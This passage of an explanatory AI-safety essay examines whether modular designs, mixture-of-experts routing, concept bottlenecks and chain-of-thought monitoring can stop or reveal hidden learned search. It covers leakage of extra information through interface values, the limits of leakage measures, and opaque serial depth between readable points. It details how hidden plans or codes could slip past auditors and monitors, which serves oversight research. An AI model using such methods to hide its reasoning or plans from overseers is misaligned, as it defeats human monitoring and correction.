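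Across about 20,000 trained models, the networks whose modules were assigned to rules by hand usually performed best. Networks that learned to divide the work among their modules usually beat the single network, though often only slightly. Their modules matched the rules poorly, and some were barely used while others covered several rules. Both problems got worse with more rules, and making the division of work depend only on the rule label helped just slightly. Training therefore repeatedly failed to find a better-scoring solution that the architecture allowed.

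Mittal and colleagues did not tune the training settings for each model, so better training might narrow the gap. *On the Specialization of Neural Modules* also argues, from theory, that the design guarantees that modules can be combined but not that they specialise. The trend with the number of rules especially weakens the claim that modular designs prevent hidden search, because modules are least likely to match their intended jobs on varied tasks, where the toy model of Hubinger and colleagues implies that search is most useful.

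*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) used only two modules, which should be an easier case. Each module had 25 neurons and received one handwritten digit. The network had to output one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. To divide the work perfectly, each module needs to recognise its own digit and send the other module one bit indicating whether that digit is odd or even.

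The researchers varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the modules that were present. For two equal modules with every internal connection in place, the modularity score Q depends only on p:

$$Q = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1-p}{1+p}$$

The maximum Q is 0.5, when the modules have no connections between them. Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways, including by training a probe to read each digit from each module. By all three measures, specialisation was weak even with Q above 0.4 and rose sharply close to the maximum. A Q of 0.4 corresponds to a p of about 0.11, or 69 of the 625 possible connections in each direction, which is still far more than the modules need to exchange one bit.

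Modules also specialised more when each received only its own digit and when they shared a narrow output layer. They specialised less when the two digits were often the same, because recognising one then helped predict the other. Modules that received both digits specialised mainly when they were too small to recognise both. As noted earlier, though, small modules may also be more likely to learn search.

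Specialisation also changed while the network ran. When the modules could exchange a lot of information, it fell as soon as they communicated. When one digit appeared before the other, the module whose digit had not yet appeared began to represent the one that was already visible. An auditor who checked the robot's perception module only at the first time step could therefore misjudge what it does later.

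Competition between groups of neurons may separate their roles better than wiring does. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026), groups of neurons compete for inputs during training and come to respond to particular classes of input. According to the paper, forcing the weights into clusters reduces accuracy and fails to give the modules meaningful roles.

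### How a mixture of experts chooses its route

A mixture of experts, a design used in some of today's largest language models, also makes its modules compete. In a standard transformer, the neurons in each layer form a feedforward part, separate from the attention heads. A mixture of experts replaces this feedforward part with many smaller ones, called experts.

When a token reaches the layer, the router reads the token's current values from the residual stream and gives every expert a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The layer keeps the k experts with the highest numbers, runs only those, and adds up their outputs:

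$$p = \text{softmax}(r(x)), \qquad y = \sum_{i \in \text{top-}k(p)} p_i\,E_i(x)$$

Here x stands for the token's values, r(x) for the router's scores and E_i(x) for the output of expert i. If k = 2 and the numbers for four experts are 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, the output is 0.5 times the first expert's output plus 0.3 times the second's. The other two experts do not run. Some models also have shared experts, which run for every token.

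Without a correction, a few experts could take most of the tokens and the rest would learn little, as in the collapse that Mittal and colleagues measured. Training therefore usually adds a load-balancing penalty:

$$L_{\text{LB}} = n\sum_{i} f_i\,P_i$$

In this formula, n is the number of experts, f_i is the fraction of tokens sent to expert i, and P_i is the average of the numbers the router gives that expert. Suppose there are four experts and each token goes to only one. If both the tokens and the router's numbers are spread evenly, the penalty is 4 × 4 × (1/4 × 1/4) = 1. If one expert gets every token with a number of 1, the penalty is 4. The penalty spreads tokens across all the experts but doesn't affect which kinds of tokens each one gets, so assigning tokens at random would also satisfy it.

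### Why experts are not sealed compartments

The experts share the residual stream with every other component of the transformer. An expert in layer 20 can use anything that an expert in layer 10 wrote there, and attention heads can carry it to other positions in the text. So one expert could generate a candidate plan and another could evaluate it several layers later, without either containing the whole search. The usual design also leaves the attention heads undivided, so it would not break up look-ahead like Leela's, which relies on them.

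The number of possible routes also limits what an auditor can check. Suppose a model has 28 layers and each picks 8 of 64 experts. The number of choices in one layer is:

$$\binom{64}{8} = 4{,}426{,}165{,}368$$

Each layer has about 4.4 billion possible combinations of experts, or 32 bits. If every layer can use any combination, one token's route through the whole model can carry up to about 897 bits, compared with about 16 bits to pick one token from GPT-2's vocabulary.

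Real routes carry less information, because the router prefers some combinations and choices in different layers are related. Still, an auditor can't list and approve every route. She can record which experts ran, which is more than an ordinary transformer offers. But the same route can produce different results when the values in the residual stream differ.

A router is usually one small matrix that scores the experts, which is far too simple to plan a useful sequence of experts across 28 layers. But because it reads the residual stream, any search in earlier layers could influence which experts run next.

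### What experts specialise in

Experts in a neural network usually specialise quite differently from human experts in subjects such as chemistry or law. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) cites earlier work in which experts responded mainly to particular tokens, prepositions or punctuation. Other work it cites found meaningful specialisation in only a few experts, or attributed the specialisation to the geometry of the activations, which is hard to interpret.

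Wang and colleagues saw the same in their standard model. They took the first 100 tokens of 12,000 documents and sorted them into 32 groups by which experts the router preferred. An AI tool labelled the groups, and typical labels were "prepositions", "proper names" and "definite articles". Tokens from a single document fell into many groups.

Their alternative, EMO, uses document boundaries rather than subject labels to encourage experts to specialise by subject. Tokens in the same document usually concern the same subject, so during training EMO makes them share a pool of experts. It averages the router's scores over the document, keeps the experts with the highest averages, and lets each token choose only from those. With 128 experts, for example, a medical document might get a pool of 32, from which each token picks 8. The pool size varies randomly between documents so that the model learns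 to work with both small and large pools.

Load balancing initially interfered with keeping each document within its pool of experts. The usual method calculates the load-balancing penalty on a few documents at a time, which pushes each document's tokens towards many different experts. Wang and colleagues instead calculated how often each expert was used over a much larger set of documents, so different documents could use different experts while each document stayed within its pool.

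EMO has 14 billion parameters, with about 1 billion active for any token. The researchers trained it on a trillion tokens, alongside a standard mixture of experts with the same design. EMO's token groups corresponded to subjects such as health, US politics, and reviews of films and books, and most tokens from one document fell into the same group. The researchers also compared expert use across 24 subject areas, scoring each pair of subjects on a scale where 1 means an identical pattern. In the standard model, most pairs scored above 0.6. EMO's scores were mostly below 0.4, especially in the later layers.

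The best evidence of functional modularity comes from removing experts. For each subject in a set of exam questions, Wang and colleagues used a few examples to find the most relevant experts and removed the rest.

| Experts kept | Drop in EMO | Drop in the standard model |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 1 percentage point | about 10 points |
| 12.5% | about 3 points | about 15 points |

Random subsets did much worse, so EMO's performance depends on keeping the right experts. Small subsets also did poorly on a catch-all category of questions, as one would expect if each subset covered a particular subject. When a standard model shared pools only in a final stage of training, the effect was weaker.

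These tests show that a small group of experts is enough for one subject, but other experts may contain the same knowledge. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers could switch off experts for risky subjects. To rely on that, developers would need to delete the group and check that the ability has gone. Every subset also keeps the attention layers, so even a very small one has much of the machinery that a search might use.

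Wang and colleagues also propose monitoring which experts run, so that someone could investigate if, for example, a maths question strongly activated the creative writing experts. This would help detect experts that don't match the subject, but it could miss a harmful plan about warehouses, which could run entirely on the warehouse experts.

### Narrow experts and masked gradients

Other designers try to make each expert narrow enough for people to understand. Monet, by Jungwoo Park and colleagues (2025), gives each layer a very large number of tiny experts, with the aim of making each one monosemantic. MoE-X, by Xingyi Yang and colleagues, is designed to keep only a few neurons active inside each expert and to favour experts with sparse activity. Wang and colleagues point out that such designs don't ensure that a group of experts can work without the others. A narrow expert may still contain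 overlapping features.

A search could stay hidden even if every expert were perfectly readable. Each expert might contain just one simple rule, like the rules that together make up the search in the Sokoban network, and an auditor who understood that rule correctly would find nothing wrong with it.

Gradient routing controls where learning takes place. Alex Cloud and colleagues proposed it in 2024. In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. Gradient routing multiplies each change by a mask that depends on the example:

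$$\Delta\theta_i = -\eta\, m_i(x)\, g_i$$

Here g_i is the gradient for weight i, η sets the training step size, and m_i(x) is 1 if example x may change that weight and 0 otherwise. Engineers could train one half of the warehouse robot's route module on deliveries to the loading bay and the other half on deliveries to the repair desk. Cloud and colleagues reported that they could remove an ability by deleting the region assigned to it, and could separate the regions responsible for different behaviours in a reinforcement-learning agent.

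This is more direct than hoping that modules will specialise, but the engineers must know in advance which examples should train which half. The mask applies only during training, so when the robot runs, each half can still use the other's activations unless the engineers cut the connections. The mask also doesn't restrict what each half learns from its examples, so each half of the route module could develop its own planner.

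### Does any of this limit the algorithm?

Document pools, competition and gradient masks all assign learning to parts based on the input. This can at least approximately determine a part's subject matter, but very different algorithms can handle the same subject. The robot's route module would receive the same positions and could run on the same experts whether it used a table or a search.

Engineers could try to sort training examples by the kind of computation each one needs. In Sokoban, for example, easy levels could train one region of the network, and levels with a blocked route could train another. But the first region might still learn to plan, since a general planner solves easy levels too.

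A single expert can run only a limited range of algorithms. It typically has two layers of weights and runs once per token in its layer, so it can't repeat a step many times by itself. The same is true of the feedforward block it replaces, so routing adds no new protection against a search that uses many layers.

Subramanian and colleagues' count module, which has no weights, is the most clearly restricted module in these experiments. It can only add up the numbers it receives, so it can't find dogs or compare plans. It is restricted because it has no weights and its input is narrow, not because of its name or how training divides up the examples. Engineers could restrict the robot's motor module in the same way by replacing it with a fixed formula that turns coordinates into wheel speeds. The route module is harder to restrict because it has to choose a path.

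## Does a narrow interface carry only what it is meant to carry?

A narrow input, like that of Subramanian and colleagues' count module, restricts a module only if the input values carry just the information their labels describe. Researchers have studied this most closely in concept bottleneck models, where one learned module passes a list of named concepts to another.

### How a concept bottleneck model works

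One module, the encoder, turns the input into a value for each concept. The other, the predictor, computes the answer from those values alone. In a common test with bird photographs, the encoder estimates 112 yes-or-no features, such as whether the wings are black, and the predictor uses them to choose one of 200 species. If the encoder gets the wing color wrong, a person can correct that value, and the predictor will compute a new answer.

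*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) points out that some recent software for AI agents has the same structure. A language model answers a fixed set of questions, and the developer writes a rule that turns the answers into a decision, such as whether an agent may take its next action.

In 2020 Pang Wei Koh and colleagues described three ways to train these models, which Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, set out as follows:

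| Training | What the predictor learns from | Can errors in the final answer change the encoder? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | the true concepts | no |
| Sequential | the encoder's values | no |
| Joint | the encoder's values | yes |

Joint training adjusts both modules at once to minimise a combined error:

$$\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_c\big(g(x), c\big) + \mathcal{L}_y\big(f(g(x)), y\big)$$

Here x is the input, c the true concepts and y the correct answer. The encoder is g and the predictor is f. L_c measures the error in the concepts, L_y measures the error in the answer, and λ sets how much weight L_c gets in training. When λ is zero, training ignores the concept error, and the model is an ordinary network with a narrow middle layer.

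The warehouse robot is an example. Its engineers train all three modules together and give points only for deliveries, not for coordinates that match a place on the floor. The motor module could therefore learn to treat the pair of coordinates as almost any code.

### Extra information in the decimals

Suppose a model has to tell apart two bird species, equally common in the data, and one of its concepts is "has wings". Both species have wings, so the true concept provides 0 bits about which species is pictured. But the encoder outputs a probability. If it gives 0.91 for every bird of one species and 0.97 for every bird of the other, the predictor can separate them by checking whether the value is above 0.94. The encoder's output then provides one full bit, which is enough to identify the species.

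Both values are correct answers to the question of whether the bird has wings, so the encoder would pass an accuracy test. Rounding each value to 0 or 1 removes the difference. Researchers call the extra information "leakage".

An interface that passes decimal numbers has a lot of room for unintended information. Twenty yes-or-no concepts can carry 20 bits, enough for about a million different messages, while twenty 32-bit numbers have a nominal capacity of 640 bits. A real network can't use all of that capacity, since tiny differences are hard to learn and easily lost, but it rarely needs much of it. For example, picking one of 200 species takes less than 8 bits.

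The robot's coordinates can also carry more than a position. In a building 100 metres across, specifying a position to the nearest centimetre takes about 13 bits per coordinate. If each coordinate is a 32-bit number, the pair has about 37 bits left over, nominally enough to encode a list of 23 turns with three choices at each. Training would have to discover such a code, and the motor module would have to learn to decode it. Still, limiting the interface to two numbers restricts it much less than it seems to. These figures are for a single message, and modules that exchange messages repeatedly can pass far more.

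### Measuring leakage

Some of the early evidence of leakage came from Margeloiu and colleagues (2021). According to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026), they mapped which parts of an image affected each concept and found that an encoder can predict a concept accurately while relying on unrelated parts of the image. Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) showed that values such as probabilities let the predictor use information about other concepts or about the answer. Havasi and colleagues (2022) linked leakage to concepts that don't fully determine the answer, as is usual with real data.

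Parisini and colleagues turned these observations into two scores. Both use mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one value reduces uncertainty about another. Concepts-task leakage (CTL) is the extra information that a predicted concept provides about the answer:

$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat{c}_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

Here c_i is the true concept, ĉ_i is the encoder's value for it, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the answer. In the bird example, H(y) is 1 bit, the predicted concept provides 1 bit and the true concept provides none, so the score is the maximum, 1.

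Interconcept leakage (ICL) is the extra information that two predicted concepts provide about each other:

$$\text{ICL}_{ij} = \max\big(0,\ S(\hat{c}_i, \hat{c}_j) - S(c_i, c_j)\big), \qquad S(a, b) = \frac{I(a, b)}{\sqrt{H(a)\,H(b)}}$$

S measures how much information two values share, on a scale from 0 to 1. The subtraction matters because true concepts are often related. For example, birds with black wings may often have black tails, and an encoder that reproduces this relationship isn't leaking. The ICL score rises only if the encoder's values for wings and tail are more closely related than the true ones. To summarise a whole model, Parisini and colleagues average the scores over all concepts or pairs.

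The researchers trained two models on pictures of simple 3D shapes, one with λ = 0.1 and the other with λ = 0.01. In ordinary tests, both predicted the concepts and the answers perfectly to three decimal places. The researchers then replaced every predicted concept with its true value. The model with λ = 0.1 did as well as a predictor trained on the true concepts from the start, while the model with λ = 0.01 did 67 percentage points worse than that predictor. Its own predictor had been using information other than the concepts, which was lost when the true values replaced the predicted ones.

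Across eight datasets, CTL's correlation with the damage from supplying true concepts ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, so it is a useful warning sign, though a fairly rough one on some data.

Other measures support the general finding. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, measure leakage using the concepts that should be least useful for predicting the answer. They train one simple classifier on the encoder's values for those concepts and another on the true values, and count any advantage of the first over the second as leakage. In models that learn their concepts from other AI models instead of from human labels, they found that accurate concepts often did not score well on this and related measures.

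A score computed from one or two concepts at a time can miss information encoded across several. Suppose the last digit of "has wings" is randomly odd or even, and the last digit of "has a long tail" has the same parity for one species and the opposite parity for the other. The two digits together always identify the species, but CTL and ICL are both zero because neither digit alone reveals the species or predicts the other digit.

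Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, propose a measure that could catch this, because it considers all the concepts at once:

$$I(y; \hat{c} \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat{c}, c)$$

Leakage can be measured as the uncertainty about the answer that remains when the true concepts are known, minus the uncertainty that remains when the encoder's values are known too. To estimate it, Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier on the true concepts and another on the concepts and the encoder's values together. They tested the method on artificial data with 30 known levels of leakage. The estimates mostly followed the true level, but they depended on the type of classifier and were occasionally negative, although true leakage cannot be. The method also detects a code only if the classifier can learn to decode it.

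All these measures need the true concepts, and all except ICL count only information that helps predict the answer, which limits their use for detecting learned search. If the spare digits of the robot's coordinates contained a rejected route that had no bearing on whether the parcel arrived, the scores could be zero.

### A low score without a bottleneck

Skirzyński and colleagues applied CTL and ICL to four designs trained to sort pictures of cartoon robots into two fictional types, Glorps and Drents, which differ in body parts such as the head, mouth and feet. They report these scores for one training run per design, so small differences could be due to chance.

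| Design | CTL | ICL |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck model | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic model | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Energy-based model | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

The concept embedding model represents each concept with a list of numbers instead of a single value, and the probabilistic model uses a spread of possible values. Both have more room for extra information, so their higher scores make sense.

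The energy-based model uses one description of the image both to detect the concepts and to predict the answer. Unless someone corrects a concept, the answer comes from the image and not from the concept values, so the concepts don't have to carry extra information. This is why the model's leakage scores are so low. An auditor who relied on those scores would rate this design best, even though it bypasses its interface.

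The standard model shows the opposite problem. Its CTL is above zero because its concept probabilities contain extra information, but its predictor learned from the true concepts and in effect uses only rounded values. When Skirzyński and colleagues supplied the model's own concept answers, rounded to yes or no, its average accuracy did not change.

Supplying a model's own rounded answers therefore tests the effect of losing the decimals, because it removes them without changing what the concepts mean. The researchers also ran this test on models whose concept labels came from automated tools. In one, the rounded answers lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points on the affected cartoon robots, and true answers lowered it by 14.7. Most of the harm from supplying true answers to this model seems to come from losing the decimals.

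The same kind of model did even worse on 25 species of real birds. In a single run, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 44.5% after the researchers corrected every concept. The accuracy of a model trained on human concept labels rose from 39.6% to 70.6%.

### The missing half of the training objective

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that leakage follows directly from how these models learn. Training requires the value for "has wings" to contain the information about wings, but doesn't require it to exclude other information. In the worst case, the value could encode the entire photograph and still satisfy the training objective, as long as it showed whether there are wings.

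This explains why putting more weight on the concepts, by raising λ, doesn't eliminate leakage. Parisini and colleagues found that raising λ reduced leakage but never to zero, and that at high values the models either learned the task badly or started leaking more again. A larger λ makes the concept values more accurate, but in the bird example they were already accurate.

Almudévar and colleagues add the missing requirement as a penalty. For each yes-or-no concept, the target score is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The penalty grows with the square of the distance between the encoder's score and the target, so all winged birds should end up with the same score. They also add random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every score, which makes small differences hard to read.

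In the bird example, the probabilities 0.91 and 0.97 correspond to scores of about 2.3 and 3.5. With the noise alone, the predictor's best guess from this concept would be right about 72% of the time instead of always. The penalty then pulls both scores towards 3, where the difference disappears.

This is a more principled repair than a larger λ, but it is still only one term in the training loss, so training may keep some of the leak if that reduces the answer's error by more than it adds to the penalty. The method needs a true label for every concept in the training data, and it can't guarantee that the encoder will behave the same on unfamiliar inputs. It would at least make some failures easier to notice, because an engineer could flag any score far from both 3 and −3.

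### When the concepts are not enough

Espinosa Zarlenga rejects the goal of removing all leakage because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. If a model has to recognise reptiles and nobody included "has scales", a predictor limited to the true concepts will make mistakes that no correction can fix, so some leakage may be necessary for good performance. He calls leakage benign if the model stays accurate and still responds properly when people correct its concepts, and he proposes training models to do well when they receive all the true concepts.

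He also argues that critics blame leakage for a problem that an incomplete set of concepts would cause anyway. If important concepts are missing, a model can't fully explain its answers even without leakage.

Parisini and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about the same situation. They describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade, which is how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts covers. If the model encodes a clue about the spread in the tumour-grade value, a doctor who corrects the grade may unknowingly erase the clue. They think a task isn't suitable for this kind of model if engineers can't find enough concepts for it.

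The cartoon robots provide some support for both sides. In one version, the concept list covered only six of ten foot shapes, so 40% of the test robots had feet that no concept described. Without corrections, the concept embedding model was right 85.8% of the time and the standard model 77.6%, so the extra information helped. With every concept corrected, the difference was only about two percentage points. A probe trained on the embedding model's values for robots with the unlisted foot shapes could tell pointy feet from flat ones with 99% accuracy, but the model's predictor made little use of this information.

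Whether leakage is acceptable depends mainly on what the interface is for. Espinosa Zarlenga's standard suits a doctor who wants accurate advice and the ability to correct it. It is not enough for a safety auditor, who wants to know that nothing important passes between the modules unseen, because a model can meet the standard even if a great deal of information passes that way. Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that leakage can make corrections much less reliable when the data changes, which is when an auditor would most need them to work.

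### Rounding, fixed predictors and bypasses

The simplest remedy is to let only yes-or-no values, called hard concepts, cross the interface. Rounding to these values completely removes the code in the bird example, but sources disagree about whether it removes all leakage. Parisini and colleagues state that models with hard concepts have no leakage by definition, and their leakage scores for such models were close to zero. Makonnen and colleagues cite Mahinpei and colleagues' finding that hard concepts also leak, though less.

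The disagreement may be due to differences in training. Parisini and colleagues use "hard" only for models with independent training, where the predictor learns from true concepts and so cannot learn a code. If the predictor learns from the encoder's rounded values instead, it can use the encoder's mistakes as a code. With 20 concepts, an encoder that gets at most one wrong on each picture is at least 95% accurate. But it can make either no mistake or a mistake on any one of the 20 concepts, and these 21 possibilities can carry about 4.4 bits, enough to tell apart 21 species that share all the same concepts.

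Rounding and independent training therefore work best together. A predictor written by hand gives the same protection, since it can't learn to read a code. For the warehouse robot, the engineers could round the coordinates to the nearest 10 centimetres and train the motor module separately to drive to known points. Rounding would remove the spare digits, and separate training would not teach the motor module to treat an odd choice of destination as a signal. However, such a model can't compensate for a missing concept, so its accuracy may suffer.

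Engineers often choose a predictor that only adds up weighted concepts because people can read it easily. But if the answer depends on combinations of concepts, this predictor can't work it out, and joint training can push the missing calculation into the encoder. Parisini and colleagues found more leakage in seven of nine comparisons when the predictor was too simple for the task. An auditor who reads a very simple predictor should therefore check whether the difficult part of the calculation has moved to the encoder.

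Some designs instead give the extra information its own route, a bypass that carries values from the input directly to the predictor. This could reduce the pressure to hide information in the named concepts. Engineers can also delete the bypass and see which abilities disappear. But the values in it have no labels, so people know where the unexplained information is but not what it means. Parisini and colleagues also warn that the predictor may come to depend on the bypass and ignore the concepts.

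Concept embedding models can carry a lot of unintended information even without a separate bypass, because the lists of numbers they use to represent concepts have plenty of room. Parisini and colleagues cite an experiment on the bird photographs in which the model's accuracy stayed essentially the same when researchers removed up to 90% of the concepts, so it can't have depended much on the named concepts.

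### Leaked information and learned search

Leakage shows that people can't see everything that passes through an interface by reading its labels. It doesn't show that either side runs a search. Most of these models classify images, and Hubinger and colleagues expected most image classifiers to run no search. Training can produce the values 0.91 and 0.97 just by finding a feather pattern that differs between two species, without comparing any candidates.

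To connect a leak with learned search, an auditor would have to show what the extra information does. In the robot, she could try to decode the spare digits of the coordinates. If they described a second route, and editing them changed which way the robot went when the main route was blocked, she would have good evidence that the modules were exchanging candidate plans. If they only recorded how slippery the floor was, she would have found a leak but no evidence of search.

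A module can also search without the interface showing it, by comparing many candidates internally and passing on only the one it selects. If the robot's route module searches for the charger, the coordinates it sends can still be rounded, correctly labelled and free of any hidden code.

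## How much computation can run between two readable points?

A module can search internally even when its interface is readable, so auditors who can read only the interfaces need to know how much computation can run between consecutive readable points.

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) propose a way to calculate how much computation can run between readable points. They define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest chain of computation steps that passes through no human-readable point. They designed the measure for language models, where the main readable points are written words.

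### Chain of thought as an interface

A language model writes one token at a time. For each token, it makes one pass through its layers from bottom to top, adds the token to the text, and starts again. Attention also carries information from earlier positions to later ones, so a later pass can use values computed in an earlier one, as Claude does with its planned rhymes. But each layer reads only what the layer below it produced, so attention can't carry information from a higher layer to a lower one.

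*Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* explains that an upper layer can influence lower layers at later positions only through visible tokens. A calculation too long for one pass therefore has to continue in the text the model writes. Many models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and this text is an interface between passes, just as the robot's coordinates are an interface between modules.

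### Counting the steps

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure a pass by the depth of a circuit. Counting layers would be simple, but engineers don't agree on what counts as one. A circuit is a set of gates joined by wires, with no loops. Each gate does one simple operation, such as adding two numbers, picking the larger of two, or applying a function to one. The circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output. Gates that could work at the same time don't add to each other's depth.

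Because a gate takes at most two numbers, a long sum needs several levels. With four numbers, the first level adds them in pairs and the second adds the two results. Adding n numbers takes ⌈log₂ n⌉ levels (the brackets mean rounding up), so 1,024 numbers need ten levels.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output:

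- In the first hidden layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight (1 step) and applies its non-linear function (1 step), for a depth of 2.
- In the second, each neuron multiplies four values by weights (1), adds them up (2) and applies its function (1), for a depth of 4.
- The output multiplies four values by weights (1) and adds them up (2), for a depth of 3.

The total depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. The 16 multiplications in the second hidden layer count as one step because they can all happen at once.

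The same function can have many circuits, some of them needlessly long, so the formal definition uses the shallowest:

$$\text{Depth}(f_\theta) = \min_{C}\ \max_{P \text{ in } C}\ \text{Length}(P)$$

Here f_θ is the function that a network with weights θ computes, C is any circuit of reasonable size that computes it, and P is any path through C. Without the size limit, any function would count as shallow, because C could be a giant table with an answer for every possible input.

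Finding the shallowest circuit for a large network is usually impractical, so researchers count the steps in one circuit that works. This gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. If the bound isn't exact, it overstates that depth, which is the safer error.

Opaque serial depth measures only the paths between readable points. A chain of thought with 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 passes through the network, one after another. If people can read every token, the opaque serial depth is only that of a single pass.

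Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated bounds by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models, at the longest text each one supports:

| Model | Layers | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Text length affects the bound even less. For the smallest model, the bound is 4,370 + 8 log₂ T steps, where T is the number of tokens, so doubling the text adds eight steps.

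### How depth grows in other designs

Some designs let the unreadable path continue past the end of a pass. A recurrent network passes hidden values from each token to the next. In a latent chain of thought, the model feeds its final activations back into its first layer instead of writing a token. Shibo Hao and colleagues proposed one such design, COCONUT, in 2024. An opaque memory stores activations and returns them in later conversations.

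The table shows how the bound grows in each case. L is the number of layers, D is how many numbers represent each token, T is the length of the text and K is the number of latent steps.

| Design | What the longest unreadable path covers | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | one pass | L(log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network | all the layers and the whole text | (L + T) log D |
| Latent chain of thought | one pass for every latent step | K·L(log T + log D) |
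| Opaque memory | every earlier use of the memory | no limit set by L, T and D |

The robot's engineers could make the same mistake with memory. If the route module stored data between deliveries that the engineers couldn't read, it could develop a plan over weeks while sending readable coordinates every second.

A mixture of experts may make a model larger without making it deeper. Brown-Cohen and colleagues tested this with a program that automatically calculates bounds on depth. Its bounds for Gemma 3 are about 28% higher than those calculated by hand. The researchers designed a mixture of experts with 91 billion parameters, about 11 billion of them active for any token. The program gave it a bound of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, and they concluded that such models probably have less depth than dense ones.

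The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the experts, because the mixture has 28 layers and Gemma has 48. Scaling Gemma's figure down to 28 layers gives about 6,600, which removes nearly two thirds of the gap. The mixture also stores fewer numbers for each token, and its bound is for a text of 512 tokens, while Gemma's is for 128,000.

Newer figures suggest the opposite. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) applies the same program to the Gemma 4 family at a length of 256,000 tokens. The bound was 21,235 for Gemma 4 26B A4B, whose name suggests a mixture of experts with about 4 billion active parameters, and 13,750 for the larger Gemma 4 31B. The program may count the routing operations inefficiently, so the true gap could be smaller. Still, a token has to pass through every layer whichever experts run, so experts reduce depth only if developers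 add them in place of layers.

### What counts as readable?

All these figures depend on which points count as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't give a precise rule. They suggest checking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from what appears at a given point. They also suggest looking at training, since text is likely to be readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating people and later training didn't push hard towards other goals.

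Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, turn the second suggestion into a rule. They worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and wanted a measure that developers could calculate before training a model. Their rule has three conditions:

- The model must have started out by learning to imitate human-understandable material at that point. This can include code and images.
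- Later training must not add new kinds of output there, such as invented tokens with no human meaning.
- Nobody may modify the model to treat the tokens as another kind of data, such as a code for its own activations.

Ordinary training doesn't change the score, even if the chain of thought becomes garbled. This makes the measure easy to apply, but a low score doesn't guarantee readable text. A chain of thought can leak in the same way as a concept bottleneck, by carrying information beyond the ordinary meaning of its words. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a transformer could in theory hide computation in its text without a detectable trace.

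Researchers can look for hidden information by paraphrasing the chain of thought and letting the model continue from the new version. If the model relied on a code in the exact wording, its performance should fall. Performance can also fall because the model isn't used to the new style, so Fabien Roger, who ran this test in 2025, first gave the models a little extra training on the text.

The two groups disagree about at least one design, in which the model passes on a weighted mixture of several possible tokens instead of choosing one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count these mixtures as readable because they consist of ordinary tokens and the training is unchanged. Sheffield and colleagues don't, because the model wasn't given such mixtures when it learned to imitate text. A model that took 1,000 of these steps would be 1,000 times deeper under the second rule than under the first.

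### Loops and latent steps

For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give an approximate formula:

$$\text{depth} \approx L\,\big(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil + \lceil\log_2 S\rceil + 17\big)$$

L is again the number of layers, d is how many numbers represent each token in the residual stream, and S is the length of the text. Logarithms appear because most of the depth comes from adding long lists of numbers.

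In a model with 60 layers, d = 8,192 and S = 131,072, the base-2 logarithms of d and S are 13 and 17. Each layer therefore has a depth of 52 + 17 + 17 = 86, and the model has a depth of 60 × 86 = 5,160. Doubling the length of the text would add only 60 steps.

These figures can't be compared with the bounds in the Gemma table, because Sheffield and colleagues allow a gate to compute any function of two 32-bit values, so one gate can do several of the earlier steps. Their bound for Gemma 3 1B is 1,954 instead of 4,490.

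A looped transformer runs some or all of its layers several times before it writes each token. Running all 60 layers twice doubles the example's depth to 10,320, the same as running 120 ordinary layers once. If the model takes 1,000 latent steps instead, its depth is 5.16 million.

Sheffield and colleagues estimate that the depth of standard transformers will double only every three to four years if current trends continue. A second loop therefore adds about as much depth as several years of ordinary growth, while a long latent chain of thought adds far more. They found no open model with a written chain of thought and a depth above 17,000.

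Some looped designs also let hidden computation continue from one token to the next. Normally, a layer can look up only the values that the layer below it produced for earlier tokens. If layers at different depths share one store of these values, the first loop for a new token can read what the last loop computed for the previous token. This hidden path bypasses the written text and gets longer with each token, so an auditor who knew only the number of loops would badly underestimate its depth.

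Hidden values that pass from token to token don't always have such a large effect. Kimi-K3, an open model, has layers that pass values this way, but their updates are simple enough for a circuit to regroup, much as it can add 1,024 numbers in ten levels instead of one at a time. Sheffield and colleagues find that these updates increase the model's depth moderately, which they consider somewhat concerning, though probably less so than if extra layers had added the same depth.

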